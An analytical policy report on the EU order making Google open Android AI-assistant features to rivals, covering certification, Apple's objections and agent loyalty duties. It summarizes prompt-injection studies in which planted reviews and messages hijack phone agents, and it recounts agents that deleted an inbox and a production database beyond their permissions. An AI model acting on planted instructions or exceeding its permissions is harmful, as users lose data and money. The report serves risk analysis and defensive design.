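The smallest agent had the lowest attack success rate, but it often got lost before it reached the attack. Chen and colleagues conclude that skill at operating apps can increase exposure. Opus 5's results suggest that a developer can avoid this by training a capable model specifically to resist injection.

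Instructions in emails and text messages often fooled all four general-purpose models, perhaps because a direct message seems to carry some authority. Instructions in the output of connected tools worked least often. This is mildly encouraging for the part of the Android order that lets apps define tasks for assistants, because an agent using such tasks reads less free text from the screen. Gemini 3 Pro was the only general-purpose model fooled notably often in tasks that could cause financial loss.

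Chen and colleagues also tried adding a warning that text on the phone was untrusted. It lowered the rate from 51.6% to 37.0% for Qwen3.5 and from 57.9% to 41.5% for Gemini 3 Flash, but the number of tasks completed safely barely rose, from 58 to 60 for Qwen3.5 and from 48 to 53 for Gemini 3 Flash. The agents mostly resisted the attack and then failed to finish the user's task.

Guo and colleagues altered screenshots from ten apps to make 1,111 examples in which a comment, review or message contained planted text, then asked five models for the next action. In one example, a user wants reviews about battery life, and a fake review leads the agent to press "Add to Cart". Between 23.0% and 30.2% of the attacks worked, depending on the model. Averaged over the models, attacks worked most often in Amazon's app (43%) and least often in TikTok (20%). The test stopped after one action, so it doesn't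 show whether the agents would have completed a purchase or corrected themselves.

Both phone studies placed an attack in every task, while most real pages contain none, so they don't measure the risk on an ordinary day. They also tested models, some of them small or from 2025, without the protections of a finished assistant. Still, the results show that a company can build a working phone agent from widely available models without making it safe. Apple cites a contest in which attackers fooled all 13 leading models they tried, reported in a study by a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic.

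Even a low attack success rate can matter at scale. If a supermarket's page exposed a million agents to planted text, a 2% success rate would mean 20,000 wrong actions, and 0.1% would still mean 1,000. Anthropic notes that every page, advertisement and script a browser agent loads could carry an attack.

### When the agent simply gets it wrong

An agent can do damage even when no one attacks it. In February 2026, according to Apple, an agent called OpenClaw deleted the entire email inbox of a director at Meta who worked on AI alignment. She had told it to wait for her confirmation, but it lost that instruction. Long tasks are prone to this failure because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and agents may drop or summarise the older parts.

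Apple's second case is from April 2026. A coding agent running in Cursor, a programming tool, hit a minor technical problem and used an unrelated permission to delete a company's main database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds, and the outage lasted 30 hours.

Both incidents happened on computers, and the Android order wouldn't have prevented or caused either. But they show two weaknesses in common safeguards that also matter for phones. An instruction to ask first protects the user only while it remains in the agent's context, so the system around the model should enforce the confirmation. And a permission that an agent doesn't need for a task can turn a small mistake into a large one.

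### What consent screens can and cannot do

Users must agree before an assistant gets access to any of the Android features, so security depends heavily on how well people make that decision. Apple cites a study of 205 people by Yuhao Wu and colleagues, *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. No participant granted the right permissions for every type of data the agents requested, and nine in ten granted too much. When an agent wrongly described unnecessary data as required, 78.2% agreed to share it.

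In another study that Apple cites, Viktorija Paneva and colleagues showed 120 people the permission requests of 23 augmented reality apps. Participants confused the camera with the photo gallery and misjudged what an app needed for a task. These results don't show how many people read the screens. Someone can read a whole request and still not understand what an always-available assistant could do with the permission.

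Even careful consent can't protect a user against prompt injection. The man who ordered groceries allowed his assistant to operate the supermarket's app and send email. He did so weeks before anyone posted the fake review, and his consent covers the actions that the review triggers. Consent is a better safeguard against an assistant whose maker is dishonest or careless, because the user can refuse to give that assistant access.

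Asking the user to approve every action would catch more attacks, but it would defeat the purpose of delegating the task. Users who have approved many harmless steps are also unlikely to look closely at the next one. A more useful design would ask for approval only when the agent tries to do something outside the task, such as opening email during a grocery order, or something the user can't easily undo. The phone would have to detect these actions reliably without relying on the model, which an attacker may have manipulated.

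Warnings are harder to design because a platform can also use them to put people off rivals. The draft order therefore told Google to "refrain from adding friction" through unnecessary repeated prompts. Apple replies that people need reminders of broad access they granted long ago. Google could address both concerns by showing the same reminders for Gemini, so that they don't favour its own assistant.

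### Apple's objections to the draft

Apple sent its response to the European Commission on 13 May 2026. The order binds only Google, but the same article of the DMA applies to iOS, so a broad reading for Android could later apply to the iPhone. Apple therefore has a strong interest in a narrow reading. Its security arguments may still be right, and some are in line with the Commission's decision in July to let Google reserve five features for certified assistants.

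Apple's first concern is ambient audio. Under the draft, other companies' apps would decide whether they had heard their wake word and when to stop recording. Apple argues that devices already mistake television and ordinary speech for wake words, and that an app could abuse its position to listen on purpose. It cites a 2017 Burger King advertisement that used Google's wake phrase to set off Google Home speakers.

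That advertisement also shows that Google's own assistant has the problem. With more assistants listening, there would be more false starts, and more companies would receive the recordings. The Commission responds that rivals get live sensor data only under the same conditions of consent and awareness as Google. If Android shows an indicator while Gemini is listening, it should show one for a rival too.

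Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), who lead Android's security work at Google, object in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* that any app could ask for continuous background access without prior vetting. This objection still applies after the draft stage, because live access to the microphone, camera and screen is not among the five reserved features. This is a real gap, since spyware makers want this kind of access and the user's consent is the main barrier left when someone installs the app.

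Apple is also concerned about access to screen content and stored data. The draft covered notifications, text messages, contacts and the list of installed apps, which may be enough to identify a person. Apple warns that an assistant opened on top of a banking app would receive a picture of that app and could draw a convincing fake login over it. According to Apple, one Android trojan (a malicious program disguised as an ordinary app) targeted more than 1,000 banking apps in 2022 by imitating their screens.

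On stored data, the Commission replies that an assistant can search only what both the app and the user have chosen to share. It also lets Google require certification for this feature and for the one that follows the user's context. But an assistant opened from the home button receives the screen's contents without needing that certification. Scott Morton answers the privacy argument more broadly, saying that users themselves are asking for a product that can read their email and check their bank balance, and that a platform can set standards for outside providers. She thinks this "effectively demolishes the privacy argument". That goes too far, since someone who wants help with email has not agreed to every use of it. But her argument does mean that a platform can't treat the access itself as the harm when its own assistant has it.

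Apple objects to letting one app act inside others because the sandbox is meant to keep apps separate. If one app can control others, an attacker who takes over that app can reach the rest of the phone. Android also can't easily distinguish an agent's taps from the user's. Apple cites SharkBot, a trojan that read security codes and started bank transfers by misusing Android's accessibility functions, which help disabled people operate their phones.

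SharkBot did this without any order from the Commission, through a function that Android already offers. A dedicated feature for agents could be safer than this workaround, because the system could at least identify when an agent was acting. Gemini already controls other apps and faces the same attacks from web pages and messages. The Commission requires certification for all three action features, and certified assistants must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", as Wolters Kluwer reports. Nobody has yet set a numerical threshold for that requirement. A limit on injection success would need to specify the type of attack and the number of attempts allowed, since the rate for Opus 4.6 ranged from 17.8% to 78.6% depending on the number of attempts.

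Apple presents good evidence about how people make consent decisions, but it exaggerates when it claims that the draft reduced all protection to a single tap on "Allow". The draft also allowed verification by neutral third parties, which Apple criticises elsewhere in the same response. Apple's better point is that a user's consent can't justify harm to other people. A hijacked assistant can read messages that the user's friends wrote and send them fraudulent ones from a number they trust.

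Apple's last security objection is that the order conflicts with cybersecurity law. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 sets security requirements for products with digital elements, including operating systems. Manufacturers must "limit attack surfaces", meaning the places where an attacker can get in, and process only the data that the product needs for its purpose. *The DMA Compliance Trap* (Năsulea and Năsulea, 2026), a briefing for a network of free-market think tanks, calls these duties irreconcilable with the DMA's, because Google would enlarge the attack surface by opening a feature and breach the DMA by keeping it closed.

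The Commission responds that the Cyber Resilience Act and the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, continue to apply. This is true but doesn't explain how Google should comply when these laws conflict with its interoperability duties. The conflict is probably less absolute than Năsulea and Năsulea suggest. The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't require a product with no outside connections. If Google can lawfully let Gemini control other apps, the same function with the same checks should not become unlawful just because another company's assistant uses it. The makers of rival assistants also have duties under these laws, so Google doesn't bear all the responsibility.

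The Commission's answer is weaker on timing, because most duties in the Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted, become binding only on 11 December 2027, more than four months after Google must open the features. Truth on the Market's *Opening Pandora's Interface* adds that the DMA seems to offer a weaker security exception for access to screens and audio than for installing apps from outside the official store, although access to screens and audio may be more sensitive.

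Apple also cites the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful models to reduce systemic risks. This argument seems weaker, because the duty also applies to Google's rivals that develop such models, which gives users some additional protection when they choose another company's assistant.

### Risks from agents and risks from more agents

Much of the danger that Apple and Google describe is already present when Gemini is the only assistant with deep access. The order changes some risks more than others:

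| Risk | With Gemini alone | With several assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Present | Higher if a rival is easier to fool or if several assistants read the same message |
| The agent's own mistakes | Present | Depends on how good the rivals are |
| A fraudster posing as an assistant maker | Mostly limited to existing loopholes | Higher, because there is more access to ask for |
| Personal data in companies' hands | Mostly one company | Copies at several companies |
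| Mistaken consent | Present | More requests to judge |
| One failure that affects everyone | Highest | Lower, unless the assistants share a model |

When a user gives a task to one assistant, the number of assistants on the phone makes little difference to the risk. If the man sends his grocery order to a rival instead of Gemini, one agent still reads the planted review, and his safety depends on how well that agent resists it. Gemini 3 Pro was the easiest model to fool in Chen and colleagues' test, so keeping rivals out doesn't ensure that people use the safest agent. The test left out protections that Google and its rivals build into their finished assistants.

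Features that run all the time carry more risk when a person uses several assistants, because every assistant with access can read the same incoming message. Suppose a planted text fools any given assistant 2% of the time. If assistants fail independently, the chance that the attack fools at least one rises from 2% with one assistant to just under 4% with two (1 − 0.98²) and about 9.6% with five. Unlike screen automation on request, the order's rules on suggestions and live sensor data therefore increase the exposure of people who use several assistants.

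Kleidermacher and Liderman focus largely on fraud. They report that scams cost people $442 billion worldwide in one year and that scammers increasingly use AI. This shows that there are many capable attackers, but not how many would switch to agents. Their more specific criticism is that the final measures require a way for users to bypass certification, which a scammer could talk a victim through by phone. Twelve outside experts signed their appeal, but several are from companies that test or certify products and so may gain business from a certification scheme.

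Vetting is better at keeping out impostors than at preventing failures by honest companies. Năsulea and Năsulea point to CrowdStrike, a respected security company whose faulty update crashed computers around the world in 2024. CrowdStrike's software had control over the core of the operating system, which none of the 11 Android features gives an assistant, so a bad update to an assistant should do less damage to the phone itself. But the assistant could still send thousands of wrong messages or orders before anyone stopped it, and so could Gemini after a bad update.

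## Who decides which agents are admitted, and who supervises them

Vetting AI assistants before they get deep access to a phone can keep out fraudsters, but whoever does the vetting can also use it to keep out competitors. For this reason, the DMA lets a gatekeeper limit interoperability only to protect the integrity of its system. The Commission read this exception strictly in a 2025 order to Apple. In its July 2026 order on Android, the Commission let Google require certification for five of the 11 features Google must open.

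### What the integrity exception allows

Under Article 6(7), a gatekeeper may take "strictly necessary and proportionate measures" to stop interoperability from compromising the integrity of its operating system, virtual assistant, hardware or software features, provided it justifies them. Suppose a phone maker fears that several assistants running in the background will overload and crash the phone. If a cap on each assistant's memory would prevent this, a ban on outside assistants is not strictly necessary. To justify a ban, the phone maker would have to explain why the cap is not enough.

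Integrity is narrower than security. In the Apple decision of 19 March 2025, as quoted by Wolters Kluwer, the Commission said that legislators had considered cybersecurity and data protection as grounds for limiting access but had chosen integrity alone. On that reading, an assistant that damages system files threatens integrity, but one that reads messages with the user's permission and then sells what it learns does not, because the phone is working as its maker intended. Data protection law would have to deal with the sale.

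### Why the Apple and Android orders differ

The European Commission's 2025 decision opened nine iOS features, mostly for smartwatches, headphones and televisions (European Commission, 2025). The Commission said that a gatekeeper cannot choose which companies benefit from interoperability, because judging each company's circumstances would bring back the case-by-case investigations that legislators wanted to avoid. Apple also could not restrict access merely because other companies were not Apple and might be untrustworthy. Trust is a subjective judgement that outsiders can't check, and "absent verifiability, the gatekeeper retains broad discretion to abuse its power".

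Sixteen months later, the European Commission let Google limit the five Android features to companies that meet "certain privacy, security and integrity standards". The Commission had told Apple that legislators had rejected grounds close to privacy and security. On the same day, in its order on search data, the Commission let Google assess whether sharing the data with a particular company would pose serious cybersecurity or data protection risks. The duty to share search data comes from Article 6(11), not Article 6(7), but the Commission had ruled out this kind of individual assessment for Apple.

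A Wolters Kluwer commentary, published on 22 July before the Commission had released its full reasoning, calls the change a blatant contradiction. It suggests the most likely explanation is that the Commission thinks agents pose a different kind of risk from connected devices. That view would be reasonable, since a badly made smartwatch can leak the messages it displays, but a badly made assistant can also send messages and spend money. The orders are also easier to reconcile if outsiders can verify Google's standards, because the Commission's main complaint in 2025 was that nobody could check Apple's judgements about trust.

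### How certification will work

An assistant must become a "Qualified AI assistant" to get the restricted features, which are screen automation, structured integration with apps, control of system settings, central access to apps' stored data, and context-aware intelligence. Its maker can apply to Google or to an independent "trusted certification authority". Other kinds of service go through a separate process. Google is not allowed to add commercial conditions, such as requiring a share of the assistant's revenue.

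| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| By 1 February 2027 | Google publishes draft terms, on which other companies and the Commission can comment |
| By 1 May 2027 | Google publishes the final terms and starts accepting applications |
| Within four weeks of an application | Google or the certifier decides |
| By 1 August 2027 | Google opens the features |

A company that applies on 1 May should have its answer by 29 May, nine weeks before the deadline for opening the features. If it fails, it has some time to fix the problem and reapply before Gemini loses its exclusive access.

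The criteria must be transparent, objective, precise and non-discriminatory. Wolters Kluwer describes three kinds. An assistant must have "advanced reasoning capabilities" that let it act autonomously on a user's intentions. It must be well protected against the main risks of agents, such as prompt injection. Its developer must keep up with newly discovered AI vulnerabilities and have procedures for testing the assistant's resilience.

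Apple objected that, under the April draft, a simple game could ask for control over other apps. The reasoning requirement partly addresses this objection, but it has little to do with integrity. An assistant that only switches lights on and off could fail the requirement without being dangerous, although its maker might be able to use the separate process for other services.

The requirements for developers come close to the judgements of trust that the Commission rejected in 2025. A two-person company may have built a safe product without written procedures for monitoring it, but many users would still want those procedures in place before its assistant can read their stored data. The requirement is defensible if the certifier only checks that the procedures exist and work, but less so if it also asks whether the company is well known.

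Much will also depend on how certification handles updates, because assistants change often and a new model can behave quite differently from the one a certifier tested. If every new model needed another four-week assessment, a rival that updated monthly would spend most of its time waiting, while Google could update Gemini at once. Without any reassessment, though, a company could pass with a safe model and then replace it with an unsafe one. A sensible middle course would be to reassess only changes that affect what the assistant can do or how it treats text from strangers.

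### Suspending an assistant

Google can temporarily suspend a certified assistant's access to the restricted features if it has "a consistent body of evidence" that the assistant's practices can cause severe and immediate harm to users. Wolters Kluwer objects that the order doesn't specify how strong this evidence must be, and points out that Play Protect, Google's malware scanner for Android, has disabled harmless apps by mistake.

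A low standard can be right in an emergency. Let p be the probability that the assistant is really harmful, H the damage if it keeps its access, and L the loss if Google suspends a harmless one. Suspension does less expected damage than waiting when:

p × H > (1 − p) × L, which means p > L / (H + L)

With invented figures of €9 million for H and €1 million for L, suspension makes sense once the chance that the assistant is harmful exceeds 10%. But Google bears little of L, which falls mostly on the assistant's maker and its users, some of whom may go back to Gemini. Google would therefore have an interest in suspending on even weaker evidence.

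A quick and independent appeal would reduce this problem, though it could not bring back users who had already switched. According to Wolters Kluwer, Google appoints the body that hears appeals. The April draft had called for an independent way of settling disputes.

### How much control Google keeps

Google and its critics disagree about how much control the certification scheme leaves Google. Kleidermacher and Liderman complain that independent certifiers could give an app access to the restricted features "without any oversight by Google or device manufacturers". They want Google to have the final say on approving, suspending and revoking certificates. Wolters Kluwer reports that Google approves the certifiers and can revoke any certificate, and concludes that the order lets Google keep control over access.

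Both descriptions can be accurate. Google chooses the certifiers and can act after they decide, but it cannot veto an approval beforehand. A rival that doesn't trust Google to assess it fairly can therefore go to a certifier instead, as long as Google has approved one that is willing and able to do the work.

One argument for giving Google the veto is that it can see attacks and malfunctions across the Android phones it monitors, whereas a certifier mostly sees what the applicant sends it. Another is that if several certifiers compete for fees, applicants may prefer the most lenient one, a problem that doesn't arise with Google.

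Responsibility can also be hard to assign when a certified assistant empties someone's bank account, because the developer, the certifier and Google can each blame the others. Apple cites a paper by British regulators that calls this the "many hands" problem. Apple argues that users chose to trust the platform's maker, and that handing that company's vetting power to someone else "removes the referee from the pitch".

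The comparison with a referee doesn't quite work, because Google also competes. Kleidermacher and Liderman say that consumers expect Google and phone makers to keep their devices secure, and that other companies lack the same incentive to do so. But Google could also gain users for Gemini by refusing to admit a good rival. Its warnings about a rival could be well founded and still serve its own interests. Certifiers could benefit from Google's information without giving it a veto if Google had to share evidence of attacks and they had to consider it.

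The April draft would have required any vetting to apply equally to all developers, including Google. Apple called this a false equivalence, arguing that a platform's maker audits its own software continuously and answers for the whole system. That is a good reason not to make Google fill in the same forms as outside developers, but it does not justify exempting Gemini from the same attack tests. Gemini's underlying model was the easiest to fool in Chen and colleagues' tests. If Gemini failed a test that Google set for its rivals, Google could hardly argue that passing it was strictly necessary.

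Google also controls an earlier step, the registration of developers. It planned to require every Android developer to register from September 2026 before people could install their software, according to FSFE's *DMA* (2026), a submission to the Commission's consultation from the Free Software Foundation Europe. Developers would have to identify themselves, sign contracts and pay a fee. The foundation objects that this shuts out people who deliberately work outside Google's ecosystem and endangers developers who might face persecution. It wanted the Commission to keep access to the AI features separate from registration, so that a developer who met every security criterion would not lose access for refusing a contract with Google.

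Google says users will be able to bypass certification. Hobbyists could then try an uncertified assistant, and a company that Google had wrongly refused could still reach some users. But few ordinary users will look for such a setting, so it protects competition less than it might seem to.

Some developers mainly want access to wake words, which requires no certificate because wake words are not among the restricted features. The Open Home Foundation, which backs the open-source software Home Assistant, had complained above all about wake words, and its *A big win for Android interoperability* celebrates the order for opening them.

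### Four ways to decide who gets in

Certification is only one way to admit assistants. Relying on users' consent alone would be simpler, and Apple prefers an agent built into the operating system. Năsulea and Năsulea have proposed tiers of access. Each approach puts the decision in different hands:

| Design | Who decides | What it can catch | How a platform could use it against rivals | What outsiders can check |
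|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent alone | Each user | Apps that the user already distrusts | Alarming or repeated warnings | Almost everything, by comparing the screens for each assistant |
| Certification | Google and the certifiers | Impostors and careless developers | Vague criteria, hasty suspensions | The terms and deadlines, but not the evidence in each case |
| Operating-system agent | The platform, at every request | Harmful actions during a task | Refusing or slowing rivals' requests | Whether identical requests get identical results |
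| Tiers based on security law | Whoever certifies products under that law | Products with poor security | Moving valuable features into the closed tier | The legal standard and who has met it |

**Consent alone.** Both the platform and the assistant's maker can manipulate consent. Apple complains that the April draft let developers explain in their own words how they would use people's data, ask for consent inside their own apps and "coach" users through the screens. Scammers coach their victims in the same way. If Android showed the same standard, Commission-approved text for Gemini and its rivals, both sides would have less room to manipulate users.

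**An operating-system agent.** Here an AI agent that belongs to the platform stands between the rival's assistant and the phone. Apple calls its version the Trusted System Agent. Suppose a user asks a rival's assistant to move a dentist's appointment to Thursday and tell her partner. Based on Apple's general description, this could work as follows:

1. The rival's assistant sends the system agent a request in ordinary language to find the appointment.
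2. The system agent searches the calendar itself and returns only that appointment.
3. The assistant proposes the new time and a message to the partner.
4. The system agent checks both actions, asks the user to confirm if necessary, and carries them out.

With a system agent in between, the rival's assistant never sees the rest of the calendar. A certified assistant on Android could search the stored data directly, as far as the apps and the user allowed. A certifier also tests the assistant beforehand, whereas the system agent works during the task, when a planted instruction takes effect. The system agent could notice that an assistant ordering groceries had suddenly asked to email a stranger.

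It is uncertain how well the system agent would do this. It needs information about what the user wanted, but its only source may be the assistant, which an attacker may already have manipulated. If the system agent is a language model, planted text could manipulate it too. Fixed rules, such as never sending a screenshot of a banking app to another company, would be more dependable than the model's judgement.

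This design gives the platform the most power over competition. Apple says rivals could compete on the quality of their AI and their integrations instead of on privileged access. But they could offer only what the system agent supported, and Apple could see what their users asked for. Apple could also refuse a request as unsafe, and the rival might never learn exactly why. An outside tester could send the same 500 requests through Siri and a rival and compare the refusals, but the comparison would be fair only if Siri had to go through the same checks.

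**Tiers based on security law.** Năsulea and Năsulea would give every developer open access at the level of ordinary apps and reserve deep system access for products certified under the Cyber Resilience Act. One advantage over the Android scheme is that legislators, not a competitor, would set the standard.

However, the act's standards cover products in general, so a company could handle software flaws well and still make an agent that obeys a fake review. The act also lets the makers of many products do their own assessments. The proposal would catch more problems if it added tests designed for agents and required an outside body to run them.

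These designs can work together. A certifier can keep out impostors before release, and the operating system can still limit what a certified assistant does during a task. The Commission's order allows such limits if they are strictly necessary and apply equally to Gemini. The dispute over Siri shows how hard it is to agree on these limits before anyone has tried them.

### Siri AI and the 18-month plan

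On 8 June 2026 Apple introduced Siri AI, a new version of its assistant, and announced that people in the EU would not get it on iPhones and iPads with that year's software. They can use it on Macs and on Apple's Vision Pro headset, whose operating systems the Commission has not designated under the DMA. The Apple Watch version needs an iPhone that has Siri AI, so it is not available to them either.

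According to Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), the Commission's reading of the DMA would require Apple to let any assistant read and send messages, make purchases and act in any app as soon as Siri AI launched. Apple had proposed launching Siri AI and introducing the Trusted System Agent gradually over the next 18 months. The Commission refused this and, Apple says, every other proposal the company made.

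ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026) reports that Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, replied the next day that nothing in the DMA prevents Apple from launching new products in the EU. He said Apple had not looked for a way to comply and had only asked for an 18-month exemption. During that time, he said, agents other than Siri AI, which runs on Google's technology, would not have had an equal chance with iPhone users. He added that the Commission grants no exemptions, just as a police officer doesn't exempt a driver from the speed limit.

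The two accounts mostly describe the same offer. Apple wanted to launch its own assistant first and give rivals equal access in stages, and the Commission considered the delay for rivals unlawful. If Siri AI had launched in late 2026, the plan would have run into 2028. That delay might matter if, as Scott Morton fears, the market for assistants could tip quickly.

Five weeks later, the Commission gave Google just over a year to open features that Gemini already uses, so Apple could reasonably point out that Google got time as well. But Gemini was already on people's phones, so the Commission could only set a date for ending its advantage, whereas it could prevent Siri AI from gaining one. Google also has to meet fixed requirements by fixed dates, while Apple was asking the Commission to accept a design that nobody outside the company had tried.

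It isn't clear how much of that design existed. Apple says it "designed" the Trusted System Agent, but an 18-month rollout implies that much of it was unfinished. Less than four weeks before the announcement, in its response to the Android consultation, Apple had called such an agent a sensible alternative and added that there might be other ways to strike the balance. The announcement gives no technical specification. Without a working version, the Commission could not have tested whether a rival would get what Siri gets, and Apple could not have shown that the agent stops attacks.

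In ICLE's *EU's Android AI Mandate Could Leave Europeans With Less Choice* (2026), the competition policy specialist Dirk Auer argues that Europeans could end up with fewer assistants, and he blames the Commission's uncompromising interpretation of the DMA rather than the law itself. The case of Siri AI supports his argument in the short run, because iPhone owners in the EU lack an assistant they would otherwise have. But if the Commission had accepted Apple's offer, other gatekeepers could have asked for a head start with each new product.

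The certification scheme in the Android order may offer a way to resolve the dispute. It covers several of the kinds of access that Apple objects to, including control of other apps, and Apple could ask for a similar scheme for the iPhone. However, Apple has rejected vetting by independent bodies, and it gave no date for Siri AI on European iPhones when it announced the delay.

### Complaints or inspections

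Certification also changes how the Commission can find out whether Google is complying. Wolters Kluwer explains this with a distinction that the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz drew in 1984. In "police patrol" oversight, the authority looks for violations itself. In "fire alarm" oversight, it gives outsiders enough information to notice violations and complain. Fire alarm oversight uses fewer of the authority's resources because the people hurt by violations do most of the monitoring.

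The April draft relied more on third parties to report problems. Google would have had to supply public versions of five kinds of report, including monthly ones, as each came due. Under the final order, it must do so automatically only for the final report on each feature, and must supply public versions of the others if the Commission asks. Google still has to report to the Commission regularly, and the Commission plans to monitor it closely for two years.

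Confidentiality is reasonable for some of these reports, because monthly accounts of unreleased features could reveal Google's plans to competitors. But if rivals learn only in August 2027 that a feature works badly, they will have lost the months in which Google could have fixed it. Beta testing will help, because developers can try the features before release and complain if they are inadequate.

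Outsiders will find certification decisions harder to judge than a missing programming interface, which every developer can see. A company that fails certification knows only its own case. Suppose Google rejects a start-up because its assistant is poorly protected against prompt injection. The start-up can contest its test results, but it can't tell whether Google passed a company that had worse results and was less of a competitive threat. The Commission would have to compare the files itself and judge whether security or commercial interest explained the different outcomes.

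Wolters Kluwer therefore expects supervision to become slow and to depend heavily on the Commission's staff. Its criticism is strongest if Google handles most applications itself. If independent certifiers handle many of them, the Commission can compare their decisions with Google's.

Outsiders could regain some of this supervision without seeing anyone's trade secrets. Google and the certifiers could publish how many assistants they approved and refused, how long each decision took and which criterion each unsuccessful applicant failed. They could also publish the attack tests after retiring them, along with Gemini's results on them. Companies can ask for such rules when Google consults on its draft terms in February 2027.

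### Google's appeal

Google objected to the order in its first response, *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans*, arguing that assistants already use Android's capabilities safely because phone makers help to vet them. This is true of assistants that have deals with phone makers, but a phone maker can refuse a deal or ask for money, which the order forbids Google to do. The day after the decision, Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, rejected Google's claims (Hirst 2026, *Consumers need not fear Google's DMA privacy claims, EU's Ribera says*).

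On 29 September 2026 Google announced that it had appealed. Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data* reports two challenges at the EU's General Court in Luxembourg, one against the Android order and the other against the order on search data. Google argues that the orders would weaken privacy safeguards and create security risks for Europeans. Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) reports the company's warning about the search data.

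An appeal does not suspend a Commission decision. To get a suspension, Google would have to convince the court's president that its case is plausible and that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm. The court normally takes years to decide cases of this size, so certification will probably begin before it rules.

Both sides could use the Commission's change of position since 2025 in court. Google could argue that the Commission recognised the dangers of five features but required no certification for live access to the microphone, camera and screen. Companies that support the order could reply that the Commission has already allowed more screening than its own reading of the integrity exception permits. A ruling on what integrity covers would also bind the Commission in its dealings with Apple. Until the court rules or suspends the order, Google has to prepare the certification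 terms due on 1 February 2027.

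## Agents that answer to the user: loyalty duties, open protocols and agent identity

The Android order gives people more agents to choose from, and certification may keep out dangerous ones, but neither ensures that an agent acts in its user's interest. If the companies behind every assistant on a phone earn commission from shops, switching only changes which company collects it. Legislators could impose a duty of loyalty on the companies that supply agents, or users could run agents that no platform controls.

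### What loyalty means

Agency law governs people who act for others, such as brokers and estate agents. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) lists the duties they owe their clients: obedience, care and loyalty. Suppose a traveller tells an assistant to find, but not book, a hotel in Lyon for 12 May. An assistant that books a room anyway is disobedient, and one that searches for 12 March is careless. One that leaves out hotels that pay no commission is disloyal, even if the room it suggests is good.

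The traveller will notice the unwanted booking and probably the wrong date, but not the missing hotels. According to Goodman's *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026), even a well-meaning provider would struggle to be loyal. Shoppers weigh price and quality against status and ethics, and an agent may have to infer how much each matters to them. If it guesses wrong in good faith, the result can look just like favouritism.

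The Ninth Circuit treated Perplexity's Assistant as a tool and not a person, at least under the hacking law. A tool can't owe anyone loyalty, so a loyalty rule has to bind the company behind the agent.

### Agent advocates

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, ask whom an intermediary represents, whose interests it advances, and how far it determines what the two sides can do. A lawyer should represent one client and advance that client's interests. A platform such as Amazon stands between buyers and sellers, takes value from their dealings and sets the rules for both. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar expect most agents to occupy the same position as the platform, because platform companies already have the users and data and want a return on the billions of dollars they have invested. Newer companies such as OpenAI have the same incentive if they hope to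 become platforms.

Their alternative is the "agent advocate", an agent that the user controls and that has no competing obligations to a platform. It would run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. It could combine several social media feeds into one without the advertising, or set up a group chat among people who use different messaging services.

Kapoor and colleagues think advocates need open-weight models, because a company that rents out a model can change its terms or forbid uses that hurt its other businesses. They also want affordable computing power, open standards, and regulators who stop platforms from blocking agents. They concede that a company may be loyal at first and change later, and that earlier attempts to loosen platforms' control of digital technology often failed.

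### Who pays and who checks

Loyal agents have to compete with agents that look free. Suppose a household spends €3,000 a year through an agent whose provider takes a 5% commission. The provider earns €150 a year, so a provider that refused commission would have to charge the household €12.50 a month to earn as much. Many people would probably pick the agent that looks free.

People who can't pay might get a worse agent as well as a less loyal one. Pattison and colleagues cite early evidence that weaker agents lose out when they negotiate with stronger ones. Public funding would help, and Kapoor and colleagues want democracies to build public AI models. But governments also have views about what people should read and do, and those views could influence the agents they fund.

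A bill in the US Senate, the AI AGENT Act, would remove some of the advantage of free agents by making loyalty compulsory. Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft in June 2026 and introduced the bill in July. The draft, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), would prohibit an agent from benefiting itself to the user's detriment, causing the user foreseeable harm, or acting against the user's instructions or reasonable expectations. It would also prohibit using the user's data for advertising, profiling or sale. Users couldn't waive these duties, so a provider couldn't avoid them with a consent box. Providers could charge users a fee, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expects the duties to push them towards subscriptions, flat fees or sponsorship by businesses. Sponsorship, however, would bring back a third party with its own interests.

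The words "to the detriment of the user" leave a gap. Salvi and colleagues found no measurable loss among readers whom their chatbots steered towards sponsored books, so a provider could argue that such steering harms nobody. The rule on reasonable expectations might still prohibit it if a court accepted that people expect their agent to ignore sponsorship.

The draft requires real-time records of what an agent does for its user, which could serve as evidence for enforcement. It also lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, recognise independent certifiers. No certifier may get most of its revenue from a single agent provider or platform, but it could still get all of it from five providers paying 20% each, and so depend on the industry it checks.

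Goodman doubts that the records would settle much, because developers can't yet produce a reliable account of why an agent acted as it did. A log would show which hotel the agent booked, but it might not show the hotels the agent never looked up or the question it avoided asking. Li's simulated assistant favoured a sponsor by avoiding such a question. Certifiers would probably learn more from repeated tests with the sponsors swapped.

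### When the user's wish harms others

The draft's duties protect the user, so other people have to rely mostly on platforms, which may cut off an agent that repeatedly facilitates fraud. Pattison and colleagues argue that an agent has no more rights than the person who sent it, so a site may block it from doing anything the user could not lawfully do by hand.

That leaves lawful conduct that is fairly harmless as long as it takes effort. Someone might book tables at three restaurants and cancel two on the night. An agent could hold forty, and if thousands of agents did the same, restaurants would be fully booked but half empty. Wikipedia's volunteers have a similar worry. In March 2026 TomWikiAssist, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude, edited articles and wrote new ones until volunteers noticed and banned it. Pattison and colleagues think the ban was justified and that hundreds of such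 agents could overwhelm article reviewers.

To deal with misconduct among agents, Kapoor and colleagues propose digital clearinghouses, independent services through which agents would transact. A clearinghouse would watch for collusion and fraud and offer redress. The researchers don't expect clearinghouses to become new platforms, since each would do only one job. That limit may not be enough, because card networks also do one job and few shops can realistically refuse the big ones.

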